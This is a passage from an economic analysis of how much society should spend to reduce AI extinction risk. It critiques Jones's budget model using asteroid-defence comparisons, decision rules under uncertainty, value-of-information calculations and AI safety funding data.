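Chevalier puts the total cost at a generous $3 billion, or about $735,000 per life, which is roughly a tenth of Jones's $7.5 million benchmark. The public seems to want the programme. In a 2023 Pew survey that Chevalier cites, 60% of American adults thought asteroid defence should be NASA's highest priority, and only 9% thought NASA shouldn't do it at all.

The calculation shows how Congress valued lives only if Congress shared Chevalier's guess about the programme's effectiveness. If Congress had expected the programme to be one-tenth as effective, it would have expected to save 408 lives, and the same $3 billion would imply a value of about $7.4 million per life, almost exactly the benchmark. We can't tell from the budget alone whether Congress put a low value on life or expected little from the programme.

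Chevalier's calculation also assumes that a city-killer that hits the United States would kill all 340 million Americans. The table shows how the implied value changes if it would kill one million instead.

| Assumption about the programme | Expected American lives saved | Implied value of a life |
|---|---|---|
| Halves both risks, and either asteroid kills everyone (Chevalier) | 4,080 | $0.74 million |
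| Halves both risks, but a city-killer kills one million | 2,430 | $1.2 million |
| One-tenth as effective as Chevalier assumes | 408 | $7.4 million |
| Halves only the city-killer risk, and a city-killer kills one million | 5 | $600 million |

The last row is an extreme case, because NASA's search also covers larger asteroids. But DART's target was only large enough to destroy a city, so someone could reasonably doubt that the mission did much to protect civilisation.

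Chevalier also assumes that every dollar bought the same reduction in risk. If returns diminished, the last dollar, which shows where decision-makers chose to stop, bought less than the average one. If it achieved a tenth as much, the implied value would again be $7.4 million, even if the programme saved all 4,080 lives. But she counts only ten years of a permanent benefit, and counting thirty would lower the implied value to about $245,000.

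### What a single budget can identify

In every row of the table, the value of a life multiplied by the expected number of lives saved equals $3 billion. We can infer this product from the budget, but not either factor on its own. Jones's model has the same identification problem.

The economist Charles Manski developed an approach to such problems called *partial identification*. A researcher reports every answer that fits the evidence, then shows how much each added assumption narrows the range. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, for example, about 15% of the researchers contacted took part, and half of those, or about 7.5% of everyone contacted, gave extinction or a similar outcome at least a 5% chance. The 85% who didn't take part might all have agreed or all have disagreed, so the true share could be anywhere from about 7.5% to 92.5%. Getting a single figure of 50% requires assuming that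 the people who didn't answer resembled those who did, which may be wrong.

As in Jones's model, a budget of zero sets only an upper limit on baseline risk multiplied by the share of it that can be mitigated. That limit is about 1.2% if we count every year of cost and keep his baseline values for the effectiveness of spending and the value of life.

Knowing one factor narrows the range for the other. If a government sets its budget as Jones's model recommends, spends nothing, and says the baseline risk is at least 5%, it must believe the mitigable share is at most 24%.

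### Observations that would separate the explanations

Imagine two governments that each value 340 million lives at $7.5 million apiece. For a $3 billion safety programme to be worth its price to them, it would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 1.2 in a million. One government thinks the risk is one in a million and that the programme would remove all of it. The other thinks the risk is 0.1% and that the programme would remove a thousandth of it. Both reject the programme because they expect it to lower the risk by only one in a million.

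The simplest way to tell them apart is to ask each government how large it thinks the risk is and how much of that risk the programme would remove. Officials may have political reasons to distort their answers, so observing their choices would also help.

Suppose researchers improve the programme so that it removes ten times as large a fraction of the risk for the same price. The Southern government now expects a reduction of 1 in 100,000, worth about $25 billion, and accepts. The Northern government still refuses, because the original programme would already have removed all the risk it believes exists. A price cut would reveal less, because both governments value the original programme at $2.55 billion and would accept it at $1.5 billion.

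Researchers could also ask how much each government would pay to remove the risk completely. The Northern government would pay up to $2.55 billion and the Southern one up to $2.55 trillion, or almost 9% of American GDP. Dividing the most a government would pay for the original programme by the most it would pay for complete removal gives the fraction of the risk it expects the programme to remove. The value of life cancels out, so researchers don't need to know it. To work out that value as well, they would need the government's estimate of the risk.

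### Benefits that go to other countries

A country can also rationally spend nothing on a risk it considers both serious and reducible. Suppose the world faces a 10% risk of extinction, half of which can be mitigated, and Jones's other baseline values apply to the world as a whole. When every year of cost is counted, the first dollar returns $4.20 in benefits, and the model recommends that the world spend 15.8% of its GDP a year.

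Now suppose a country that receives 4% of the world's benefit has to decide on its own. Its return on the first dollar is

0.04 × $4.20 ≈ $0.17

The country would lose 83 cents of every dollar it spent, so its best budget is zero. If the world consisted of 25 such countries, none would spend anything to reduce a 10% risk of extinction. A country would spend money on its own only if the worldwide return exceeded $25 per dollar.

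A country has even less reason to pay if others already do. It receives its share of the benefit from their spending anyway, and diminishing returns make its own first dollar less productive. Economists call this *free-riding*. An enforceable agreement could solve the problem. If each of the 25 countries paid a dollar only when all the others did, each would receive $4.20 in benefits for its dollar.

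Chevalier sees signs of free-riding in asteroid defence, where NASA and the European Space Agency pay for nearly everything. Europe's Hera mission, which will inspect DART's target, cost about $398 million. Together with the American $3 billion, this means the world has paid about $60,000 for each expected life saved, if we count only asteroids that threaten civilisation.

However, benefits to other countries can't explain the original figure of $0.75 million, because that calculation counts only American lives. If Chevalier's guess about effectiveness is right and an American life is worth $7.5 million, the programme would have been worth buying for its benefits to Americans alone at up to ten times the price.

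She expects cooperation on AI to be harder. Other countries give up nothing when NASA deflects an asteroid, but limits on AI development could greatly reduce their economic growth. If the United States accepted such limits, countries with a greater need for immediate growth might keep developing AI and increase the risk.

### Public difficulty with small probabilities

Chevalier also suggests that people care a great deal about extinction but have trouble judging small probabilities, so they put little pressure on politicians to spend more. For AI, it is even harder for voters to judge whether the government is spending enough, because the probability is subjective. She also considers that people may really regard extinction as less bad than the sum of all the individual deaths.

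When Chevalier wrote in September 2025, Congress and the President had maintained spending on asteroid defence in the 2026 budgets but cut spending on AI risk. Jones's baseline AI risk of 1% over ten years is about 400 times her estimate of the asteroid risk to the United States. Officials might have thought the AI risk was much smaller than Jones assumes. They might also have thought asteroids were easier to stop, because the technology for deflecting them is better defined.

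### What society spends on AI safety

The best available total for AI safety spending in 2025 is about $540 million, the sum of the grants listed in the *ai safety funder bulletin*, a digest of philanthropic funders on the Effective Altruism Forum. The expected total for 2026 is about $1.8 billion. These figures cover foundations and donor funds but leave out governments and AI companies' own research. Many entries are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because one fund gives to another.

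Impatient_Longtermist (2025), in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude), put worldwide spending in 2024 at just over $100 million but gave no source, so this older figure is too weak to show how fast spending has grown. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the number of full-time AI safety staff grew from 400 in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025.

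AI companies' own spending on safety could be as important as philanthropy. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in one week of July 2026 went to safety. The company called this figure conservative because it counted work as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. Six per cent of that would be about $360 million in six months, or two thirds of the philanthropic total for all of 2025. This estimate is rough because one week may not be typical and the $5.93 billion covers more than research. It also leaves out salaries, and Business Today's *Anthropic says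 Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that some safety research relies more on human expertise than on computing power.

The 6% is well below some proposed levels. Gan notes that OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by 2023 to aligning superintelligence, and that Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

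Government totals are harder to interpret because the announcements combine different goals. UA.News' *UK announces £600 million to counter AI threats* describes a package that includes £120 million for the AI Security Institute, £60 million to invest in British companies and £18 million for a chip design academy. Canada and Germany are giving 300 million Canadian dollars to LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded to develop safe AI systems, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. The grant isn't a clear exception to free-riding. People everywhere would benefit if LawZero succeeded, but the plans also include computing infrastructure in Canada and an office in Berlin, and Canada's AI minister defended the grant as "strengthening Canada’s sovereign AI capacity".

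These figures support Jones's remark to Gilson that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we’re spending now", at least in cases where the best budget in his model is above zero. The grants expected in 2026 equal about 0.006% of American GDP, and even ten times that amount would be far below 1%. In Jones's main simulation, the best budget was above zero but below 1% of GDP in only 1.8% of cases. Actual spending therefore falls in a range that almost never contains the model's best budget, which suggests that nobody set it by such a calculation.

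One foundation, Coefficient Giving, made about three quarters of the listed grants in 2025, so the total mostly reflects what a few worried donors chose to give and doesn't show that society considers the risk negligible. No donor could fund a programme on the scale that Jones recommends, since one per cent of American GDP is about $290 billion a year. At that rate, the $25 billion that the OpenAI Foundation has pledged to several causes, including AI resilience, would last about a month.

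Donors may also have cheaper ways to save lives. A commenter on Impatient_Longtermist's post points out that charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell save a life for about $5,000. So a donor who valued every life at $7.5 million could still refuse to pay $735,000 per life for asteroid defence.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that known funding for making society resilient to AI is small compared with investment in AI itself. Private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024, so large sums are available. But investors can keep much of the return on a successful AI product, while most of the benefit of preventing extinction goes to other people. An investor who took the risk very seriously could therefore still put all her money into the product.

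## What the share of zeros in a simulation measures

In Jones's main simulation, the best budget is zero in 33.1% of cases. This is the probability that a planner who knew every input exactly would spend nothing, assuming that the true inputs follow the ranges Jones chose. It isn't the probability that society should spend nothing, because nobody setting a budget today knows the inputs. Someone who doesn't know them may have good reason to spend even if the best budget is zero in most of the simulated cases.

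### Simulated planners who know the inputs

The mitigable share may be 2% in one run of the simulation and 90% in the next. In each of the 10 million runs, the typical person knows the share with certainty and spends accordingly.

For many years, climate economists studied uncertainty in the same way, by solving a model for many different inputs and averaging the best policies. Lemoine and Rudik (2017), in *Managing Climate Change Under Uncertainty*, object that this procedure makes the modeller uncertain but not the policymaker inside the model. Averaging the policies amounts to assuming that people will learn the truth before they set any policy. Crost and Traeger (2010), in *Risk and Aversion in the Integrated Assessment of Climate Change*, make the same objection to runs of DICE, William Nordhaus's model of the climate and the economy. The average carbon tax from such runs is the expected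 value of the tax a policymaker would set after learning the truth, so in general nobody will ever set the average itself.

A later paper, *Optimal climate policy* (Crost and Traeger, 2013), compared this shortcut with the best policy for a planner in DICE who remains uncertain about how much harm warming will do. The averaged runs gave the wrong size for the effect of uncertainty and could get its direction wrong, calling for a laxer policy where a stricter one was best or the reverse. Their recommendations for what share of emissions to cut and how much to spend on cutting them also contradicted each other.

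A contradiction like this can arise when each further cut costs more than the last. Suppose that cutting emissions by 20% costs $4 billion, cutting them by 50% costs $25 billion, by 55% costs $30 billion and by 80% costs $64 billion. If the best cut is 20% in half of the runs and 80% in the other half, the average cut is 50% and the average cost is $34 billion. If the best cut at average inputs is 55%, which costs $30 billion, the averages across runs seem to support cutting less and spending more.

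Lemoine and Rudik grant that such runs are useful for showing how sensitive a model is to its assumptions. Jones says his simulation is meant to "incorporate this uncertainty" and to illustrate how robust his main result is. It does illustrate robustness, since it shows that large budgets are best across much of the ranges tested but that the best budget can still be zero. It can't incorporate the uncertainty, because the person choosing the budget in the simulation never faces it.

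Finding the same solution to be best across runs is also weaker evidence than it looks. *Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Wallace, 2000) describes a common claim that a solution is fairly safe if it remains the best one over a large range of inputs. *Sensitivity Analysis and Uncertainty in Linear Programming* (Higle and Wallace) gives a counterexample, in which a furniture company's chairs cost $10.60 to make and sell for $10. If the company knows the demand for its furniture in advance, it should never make chairs, whatever that demand is.

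But suppose the company has to buy lumber and hire workers before it knows the demand. If demand for desks and tables turns out to be low, it can make chairs to recover some of the money it has already spent on materials and labour. The best plan includes 200 chairs when demand is low. In a simulation where the company always knew the demand, it would make zero chairs in 100% of runs.

### Three budgets from the same ranges

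Finding the best budget for an uncertain planner requires reversing two steps. The simulation finds the best spending in each case and then averages. An uncertain planner has to average the benefits of spending over all the cases and then choose one budget. The result is the *optimum under uncertainty*, the single spending level with the highest expected value when the inputs are not known. In Jones's model, it solves

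1/(1 − x)² = E[αN · φ · δ0 · W · exp(−αNx)]

where E means the average over the ranges of all five inputs. The left side is the cost of giving up another dollar when she already spends a share *x* of her income. At *x* = 0, the right side is the average first-dollar return, which is about 6.1. As spending rises, the cost goes up and the benefit comes down, and they meet at about 10.6% of GDP.

The 10.6% was calculated for this report from Jones's ranges and his way of counting costs; Jones does not report it. The last column of the table, also calculated for this report, compares the average gain each budget would bring a planner who doesn't know the inputs.

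| How the planner sets the budget | Budget | Share of the best achievable gain |
|---|---|---|
| Treats the baseline inputs as certain | 15.8% of GDP | 90% |
| Uses the average of the optima | 8.1% of GDP | 97% |
| Uses the optimum under uncertainty | 10.6% of GDP | 100% |
| Spends nothing | Zero | None |

Spending the average of the optimal amounts does little harm here. Spending nothing because the optimal amount is zero in a third of the cases would give up the whole gain, which is worth about 17% of a year's consumption.

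The 10.6% is higher than the average of the optima because an uncertain planner gives more weight to cases where more is at stake. When she considers her first dollar, a case in which it returns $30 counts thirty times as much as one in which it returns $1. In an average of the optima, each case counts equally. The 10.6% is lower than the baseline 15.8% mainly because effectiveness is uncertain. If mitigation works very well, a smaller budget is enough, and if it works badly, much of the money is wasted. (The baseline also uses a risky period of 10 years, while the middle of the range is 12.5. Setting every input to its exact average gives 14.4%.)

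The average of the optima can also be too high. Suppose the planner thinks that mitigation may have no effect, but that Jones's baseline values are otherwise all correct.

| Chance that mitigation is useless | Average of the optima | Optimum under uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.9% of GDP | 8.3% of GDP |
| 70% | 4.7% of GDP | 2.7% of GDP |
| 80% | 3.2% of GDP | Zero |

In the second row, a fully informed planner would spend nothing in 70% of cases, yet an uncertain planner should spend 2.7% of GDP. In the third row, optimal spending still averages 3.2% of GDP, but the first dollar returns only 85 cents on average, so an uncertain planner should spend nothing.

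In some models the two methods nearly agree. *The Agnostic's Response to Climate Deniers*, by van der Ploeg and Rezai (2017), considers a government that can't rule out the deniers' view that human emissions don't cause warming. The best carbon price for 2020 is $21.1 per ton of carbon dioxide if the deniers are certainly wrong, and zero if they are certainly right. At even odds, the best price is $10.8, close to the $10.55 average of the two.

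Jones's result depends on how the model counts costs. If it counts every year of spending, the average first-dollar return falls from 6.1 to about 0.5, and optimal spending under uncertainty is zero. A fully informed planner would still spend something in roughly 15% of the cases. The share of zeros would therefore be about 85%, but an uncertain planner would spend nothing because the average return is low.

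Even the optimum under uncertainty assumes that the planner fixes her budget for the whole risky period. Lemoine and Rudik recommend methods that find a rule for adjusting policy as new information arrives, because a policymaker who can adapt will do better than one who commits to every step in advance. Under such a rule, the planner might spend more on reducing AI risk after a promising test of a safety method and less after a failed one.

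### Which cases are zeros

We can use Jones's ranges and the published formula to break down the zeros approximately by cause. About 30% of the zeros have a baseline risk of 1% or more, and about 53% have a baseline risk of 0.5% or more. Negligible risk therefore can't explain most of the zeros, unless a 0.5% chance of extinction counts as negligible. The figures in the next table are approximations calculated the same way.

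Fixing the baseline risk and letting the other four inputs vary leads to the same conclusion. At a risk of 1%, recommended spending is still zero in about a quarter of the runs. At 2%, the highest risk in the simulation, it is zero in about one in six. But at a risk of only 0.1%, some spending is recommended in almost a fifth of the runs.

| Baseline risk fixed at | Or mitigable share fixed at | Runs at zero |
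|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 81% |
| 0.5% | 0.25 | 39% |
| 1% | 0.5 | 25% |
| 2% | 1 | 16% |

The second column is an alternative to the first. Fixing the mitigable share at 0.05 and varying the baseline risk produces the same 81% as fixing the risk at 0.1% and varying the mitigable share. This is because both inputs range upward from zero, Jones treats every value within each range as equally likely, and the two inputs affect the budget only through their product. For every zero with a low risk and a large mitigable share, there is an equally likely one with a high risk and a small mitigable share.

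The simulation therefore can't show whether low risk or a low mitigable share is the more common reason to spend nothing. The two contribute equally because Jones gave them ranges of the same shape, and he could have chosen different ones. Ineffective mitigation can produce a zero in two ways, through a low mitigable share or low effectiveness, while low risk can do so in only one, but this also results from the model's design and isn't evidence about AI.

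The total share of zeros depends on the same choices. If Jones had drawn the baseline risk from a range of 0 to 1% instead of 0 to 2%, the share would have been about 47% instead of 33.1%. Drawing the mitigable share from 0 to 0.5 instead of 0 to 1 would have had exactly the same effect. In either case, the average first-dollar return would have been about 3, so an uncertain planner using the published formula would still have spent money.

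### When high risks are harder to reduce

The *Discussion* page in the documentation for mogp-emulator, a statistical software package, explains that when a modeller specifies each input's range separately, the probability of any combination of values is the product of their separate probabilities. Jones specifies the ranges this way, so someone who accepted them and then learned that the baseline risk was 2% would have no reason to change her mind about how much of that risk people could remove.

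In reality, the same facts may determine both how high the risk is and how much spending can reduce it. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that alignment is extremely hard, the risk is high and research can do little about it. But if the main danger is that companies will skip precautions they already know about, the risk without spending could be high and fairly easy to reduce.

For example, suppose the baseline risk is either 0.2% or 1.8%, with even odds, and the mitigable share is either 0.1 or 0.9, also with even odds. The averages are 1% and 0.5, the same as Jones's baseline values. Effectiveness is 0.2, the risky period is ten years and the value of a life is $10 million.

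| Relation between the two inputs | Average first-dollar return | Cases at zero | Optimum under uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The high risk is the hard one to reduce | 0.49 | 100% | Zero |
| No relation | 1.36 | 75% | 7.2% of GDP |
| The high risk is the easy one to reduce | 2.23 | 50% | 18.1% of GDP |

Spending is worthwhile only when the risk is high and can mostly be mitigated, in which case the first dollar returns $4.41. If the inputs are independent, this happens a quarter of the time, which is enough to justify a budget of 7.2% of GDP. If a high risk is always hard to reduce, it never happens. Each input has the same possible values and odds in all three rows, so someone who saw only those couldn't tell whether the best budget was zero or 18.1%.

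These results use the published formula. Counting every year of cost would divide the returns by ten and make the best budget zero in all three rows. The relation between the inputs would still matter at higher risk levels, where the average return is closer to 1.

### Planning for the worst case

The calculations so far average over the possible cases, which requires a probability for each. Jones assigns equal probabilities within each range for convenience, but a planner might not trust any such assignment. Lashkari suggests a rule that doesn't require one. The planner considers a set of possible probabilities of catastrophe, finds each action's worst outcome across that set, and chooses the action whose worst outcome is least bad.

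What the rule recommends depends on what the planner is unsure about. If she is unsure only about the baseline risk, the worst case is the highest risk in the range, whatever she spends. With a range of up to 2% and the other inputs at their baseline values, she would spend as if the risk were 2%. Under the published formula, that raises her budget from 15.8% of GDP to 23.2%. (If every year of cost counts, a 2% risk is still too low to justify spending.)

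If mitigation might be useless, the same rule recommends spending nothing, even though it sounds extremely cautious. The worst case is then a high risk that no amount of money can reduce, so spending makes the decision-maker poorer but no safer.

van der Ploeg and Rezai reach the opposite conclusion about climate change, even though they also include a case in which the policy is useless. Their model gives the following gains in welfare, as a percentage of current world GDP, compared with doing nothing when the scientists are right.

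| Who is right | Price carbon | Don't price carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Climate scientists | 17% | 0% |
| Climate deniers | 34% | 41% |

If the deniers are right, a carbon price is useless, but the world is also in much less danger. The worst case is therefore the one in which the scientists are right and the policy works, so the rule recommends pricing carbon. The case in which the deniers are right resembles a zero caused by negligible risk. Their table has no case resembling a zero caused by ineffective mitigation, which would be dangerous warming that a carbon price couldn't reduce.

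Other rules fall between averaging and planning for the worst. Economists call a dislike of not knowing which model or probability is correct *ambiguity aversion*. In van der Ploeg and Rezai's version, a planner with no ambiguity aversion maximises expected value, and one with unlimited ambiguity aversion plans for the worst case. A planner with no ambiguity aversion would set a carbon price of $15 if the deniers had a 30% chance of being right, while a highly averse planner would set the same price even if that chance were 66%. In Jones's model, ambiguity aversion would raise the budget if the planner were unsure how large the risk is, and lower it if the planner were unsure whether mitigation works.

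### Minimising regret

Another rule that doesn't use probabilities is to choose the action with the smallest possible maximum *regret*, which is the difference between the outcome the planner gets and the best one she could have had if she had known the truth. In the climate table, pricing carbon when the deniers are right causes a regret of 7% of world GDP, and not pricing it when the scientists are right causes a regret of 17%, so this rule also recommends a carbon price.

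The next table applies all three rules to Jones's model under the published formula. The planner thinks Jones's baseline might be correct but also considers one alternative. In the middle column, the alternative is that there is no risk. In the last column, it is that the risk is still 1% but nothing can reduce it. Only the first rule needs probabilities, and the table uses even odds for the baseline and the alternative.

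| Rule | The alternative is no risk | The alternative is useless mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Highest expected value | 8.3% of GDP | 8.3% of GDP |
| Smallest possible regret | 6.4% of GDP | 6.4% of GDP |
| Best worst case | 15.8% of GDP | Zero |

A zero affects expected value and regret in the same way under both explanations, because either way the planner loses exactly what she spent. The explanation matters only under the worst-case rule, so a planner who uses that rule needs to know why a case is at zero.

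A planner who minimises her largest possible regret will spend nothing only if spending nothing is best in every case she considers. If even one case justifies some spending, a small budget reduces that regret. This holds however the model counts costs.

But the rule is sensitive to extreme cases. Across Jones's full ranges, the budget that minimises the largest regret is about 27% of GDP under the published formula, compared with the 10.6% that maximises expected value. The main reason is a case at the edge of the ranges, in which the risk is 2%, people could remove all of it, a life is worth $15 million and the danger is five years away. The worst-case rule gives a budget of zero across the same ranges because they also include a 2% risk that nobody can reduce. Under either rule, a case with almost no probability in the simulation determines the budget, so a planner has to decide which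 cases are plausible enough to include.

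## How to report the uncertainty

Someone who hears only that the best budget is zero can't tell whether to relax, look for a better method or pay for more research. A small example shows the few extra figures that would let them decide.

### Three towns that spend nothing

Three towns are each considering a flood barrier that costs $20 million. Town A expects $15 million of flood damage, and the barrier would certainly prevent all of it. Town B expects $100 million of damage. Its engineers estimate a one-in-four chance that the ground can hold the barrier. If it can, the barrier would prevent $60 million of damage. Town C also expects $100 million of damage, but it stands on sand, and the barrier would certainly fail.

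None of the three towns should build. Town A would pay $20 million to save $15 million. Town B would also save $15 million on average, and Town C would save nothing.

Suppose a survey could reveal for certain whether the ground would hold. Town B would build only after a good result, which gives it a one-in-four chance of gaining $40 million ($60 million − $20 million), so the survey is worth up to $10 million. This is the *value of perfect information*. It is zero in the other two towns, because no survey would change their decisions.

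| Town | Spending | Return per dollar | Remaining loss | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Zero | 0.75 | $15 million | Zero |
| B | Zero | 0.75 | $100 million | $10 million |
| C | Zero | 0 | $100 million | Zero |

The remaining loss distinguishes Town A from the other two, and the value of information distinguishes Town B from Town C. The return per dollar alone can't distinguish all three towns because it is the same in Towns A and B.

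Real surveys are sometimes wrong, and one that was right 80% of the time would be worth $5 million to Town B. Information is worth most when the decision is close. If the chance that the ground holds were one in three, building would break even, and a perfect survey would be worth $13.3 million.

Town C could still benefit from research, despite the zero in its last column. A survey would add nothing to what the town knows, but a barrier that worked on sand, cost the same and prevented $60 million of damage would be worth $40 million to the town. The value of information covers only learning what an input is, so a report should list the value of changing the input separately.

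### The value of information in Jones's model

Let *x* be the budget, θ the full set of inputs and U(x, θ) the resulting welfare. The value of perfect information is

E[max U(x, θ)] − max E[U(x, θ)]

where E averages over the inputs and "max" means choosing the best *x*. In the first term, the planner learns the inputs and then chooses. In the second, she has to choose before she knows them. Lemoine and Rudik point out that an ordinary simulation already supplies the first term, which is welfare averaged over the runs. Jones's 10 million runs therefore contain half of the calculation, although he reports only the budgets.

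The value of learning a single input θᵢ is

E[max E[U(x, θ) | θᵢ]] − max E[U(x, θ)]

Here the planner learns θᵢ, averages over everything she still doesn't know, and then chooses.

Jones calculates neither value. Approximate arithmetic on his ranges gives a value of about 6% of a year's consumption for learning all five inputs under the published formula, and about 3% if every year of cost counts. In the second case, the information has value even though a planner without it would do best to spend nothing, which puts her in the position of Town B. For the United States, 3% of a year's consumption is nearly $600 billion, the most that any study of the inputs could be worth.

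The next table, which counts every year of cost, shows which inputs are worth learning.

| What the planner learns before deciding | Value as a share of a year's consumption |
|---|---|
| All five inputs | About 3% |
| Effectiveness of spending | About 0.5% |
| Baseline risk | Almost nothing |
| Mitigable share | Almost nothing |
| Baseline risk and mitigable share together | About 0.6% |
| Value of a statistical life | Nothing |
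| Risky period | Nothing |

If the planner learned that the baseline risk was 2%, the top of Jones's range, the average return on the first dollar would rise only to $1.05, so she would hardly change her budget. Learning that all of the risk was mitigable would have the same small effect. Learning both could justify substantial spending. A report should therefore show the effect of learning important pairs of inputs together, as well as the effect of learning each input alone.

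Surveys of AI researchers have focused on the size of the risk. Within Jones's range, knowing the exact size would be worth little without knowing how much of the risk people could remove. Knowing the size would be worth far more if the risk could be as high as 10%.

### What to report beside the budget

Jones lists the remaining risk for twelve named cases but not for his simulation. When the budget is zero, the remaining risk is the baseline risk, which averages about 0.7% across the simulation runs that recommend spending nothing. Reporting that average beside the 33.1% would stop readers from assuming that a recommendation to spend nothing means AI is safe.

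The first-dollar return shows how close a zero is to the threshold. Returns of 95 cents and 5 cents both lead to a budget of zero, but a modest change in the evidence could reverse only the first result. Across Jones's ranges, the average return under the published formula is about $6.10, the median is about $2.40, and one case in ten returns more than about $16. This spread explains why an uncertain planner should spend even though a third of the cases are zeros. About a third of those zeros have a return above 50 cents, so doubling the baseline risk would make spending worthwhile in them.

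A report should also group recommendations to spend nothing by which input would have to change to make spending worthwhile. Project appraisers call the level at which an input changes the decision a *switching value*. The table gives switching values for three earlier cases under the published formula. Case A has a 0.1% risk and fairly good methods for reducing it, case B has a 1% risk and weak methods, and case C has a 10% risk that people can barely reduce.

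| Case | Baseline risk needed | Mitigable share needed | Effectiveness needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.24% instead of 0.1% | No value is enough | 0.81 instead of 0.5 |
| B | 1.6% instead of 1% | 0.78 instead of 0.5 | 0.15 instead of 0.1 |
| C | 16% instead of 10% | 0.08 instead of 0.05 | 0.15 instead of 0.1 |

In case C, raising the mitigable share from 5% to 8% would be enough to change the recommendation, which suggests looking for new methods. Most recommendations to spend nothing will appear under more than one input, so the report should show the overlaps instead of assigning each one to a single category.

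Readers also need to know where the ranges come from. Jones sets the low end of his range for the value of life at $5 million because existing estimates may be too high, and the high end at $15 million to allow for benefits of AI such as longer lives. He gives no comparable reasons for his ranges for the mitigable share or the effectiveness of spending.

Calling a range "conservative" can mislead. *A Framework for Classifying and Comparing Models of Cyber Security Investment* (Rue, Pfleeger and Ortiz, 2007) defines conservative assumptions as those more likely to understate than overstate the change from the initial situation. Jones's low range for the risk is conservative in this sense when he uses it to argue for spending, but not when someone uses the same model to argue for a budget of zero, because a low risk then supports the conclusion.

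Five inputs form ten pairs, and nobody has the evidence to estimate ten correlations. Analysts can still run the simulation twice more, once assuming that higher risks are harder to reduce and once assuming that they are easier to reduce. If the best budget is zero in only one of those runs, readers will know that the answer depends on this correlation.

Finally, a paper should report the optimum under uncertainty alongside the average of the optima, because only the first is a recommendation to someone who doesn't know the inputs.

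### Maps of the zero region

Jones's map of the inputs that justify spending uses a cutoff of 0.5% of GDP. The border for any spending at all lies exactly where the return on the first dollar is 1. The table gives points on that border under the published formula, assuming a value of life of $10 million and a risky period of ten years. Each entry is the mitigable share above which spending becomes worthwhile.

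| Baseline risk | Effectiveness 0.1 | Effectiveness 0.2 | Effectiveness 0.5 | Effectiveness 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | None | None | None | 0.51 |
| 0.5% | None | 0.73 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| 1% | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| 2% | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

"None" means that the best budget is zero even if all of the risk is mitigable. If every year of cost counts, the 0.1% row describes a risk of 1%, and the 1% row describes a risk of 10%.

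Readers can find their own beliefs on such a map without accepting anyone else's probabilities. But the map can show only three inputs, two on its axes and a third through a separate line for each baseline risk. The other two inputs have to stay fixed. If the value of life were $5 million instead of $10 million, every number in the table would double, and some points now outside the zero region would fall inside it.

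A map can fit more inputs if some of them are multiplied together. For example, a single axis could show the baseline risk multiplied by the mitigable share. This puts cases B and C at the same point, although the remaining risk is 1% in one and 10% in the other. Colouring each point by its remaining risk would show the difference.

The size of the zero region isn't a probability either, because a correlation between two inputs can move most of the simulated cases across the region's border without changing the border.

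### What existing guidance asks for

Health economists face a similar problem when they advise on paying for a treatment whose effects are uncertain. Two of their professional societies, ISPOR and the Society for Medical Decision Making (SMDM), published joint recommendations. Briggs, Weinstein and Fenwick (2012), in *Model parameter estimation and uncertainty analysis*, distinguish four things that a single range can blur. Applied to AI risk, they are:

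- *Stochastic uncertainty*: whether extinction happens if its probability is 1%.
- *Parameter uncertainty*: whether the probability really is 1%.
- *Heterogeneity*: differences between people, such as the years of life that a 30-year-old and a 70-year-old stand to lose.
- *Structural uncertainty*: whether the model has the right form.

Jones simulates only parameter uncertainty, whereas ISPOR's *Uncertainty Of Modeling* (2012) calls for "addressing both parameter uncertainty and model structure". The way he adds up costs is part of the model's structure, and changing it cuts the baseline budget from 15.8% of GDP to zero. That drop is bigger than any in his table of alternative inputs, and running more simulations would not have revealed it.

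Briggs and colleagues recommend presenting uncertainty about the decision itself with the value of perfect information and *cost-effectiveness acceptability curves*. Such a curve shows how often an option is worthwhile at each price that society might put on the benefit. In Jones's model, some spending is worthwhile in about 54% of cases if a life is worth $5 million, 68% at $10 million and 74% at $15 million. The curve shows how much this percentage depends on the value of life, but like the share of zeros, it counts every case equally. The value of information also accounts for how much is at stake in each case, so both are worth reporting.

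Circular A-4, issued by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), sets out American rules for regulatory analysis. An executive order of 31 January 2025, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (White House, 2025), told OMB's director to revoke the 2023 version and reinstate the 2003 one. *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (Cordes, 2026) confirms that the 2003 version is back in force. A mitigation budget would more naturally come under Circular A-94, which covers federal programmes. The director, Russell Vought, replaced the 2023 version of A-94 with the 1992 one, as he announced in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025).

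The older guidance, OMB (2003), lists formal probability analysis of rules above a billion-dollar threshold among its key features. One per cent of American GDP is about 290 times that threshold. According to Cordes, OMB also tells analysts in the 2003 circular to focus on benefits to US citizens and residents and to report effects abroad separately. For extinction, that would leave about 96% of the lives at stake out of the main calculation, so a report has to specify whose lives it counts.

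The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, asks for expected values, upper and lower bounds, and any studies that don't support the estimates. By that standard, a report on AI risk that cites the surveyed researchers' median estimate of 10% should also cite Yann LeCun's estimate of less than 0.01%.

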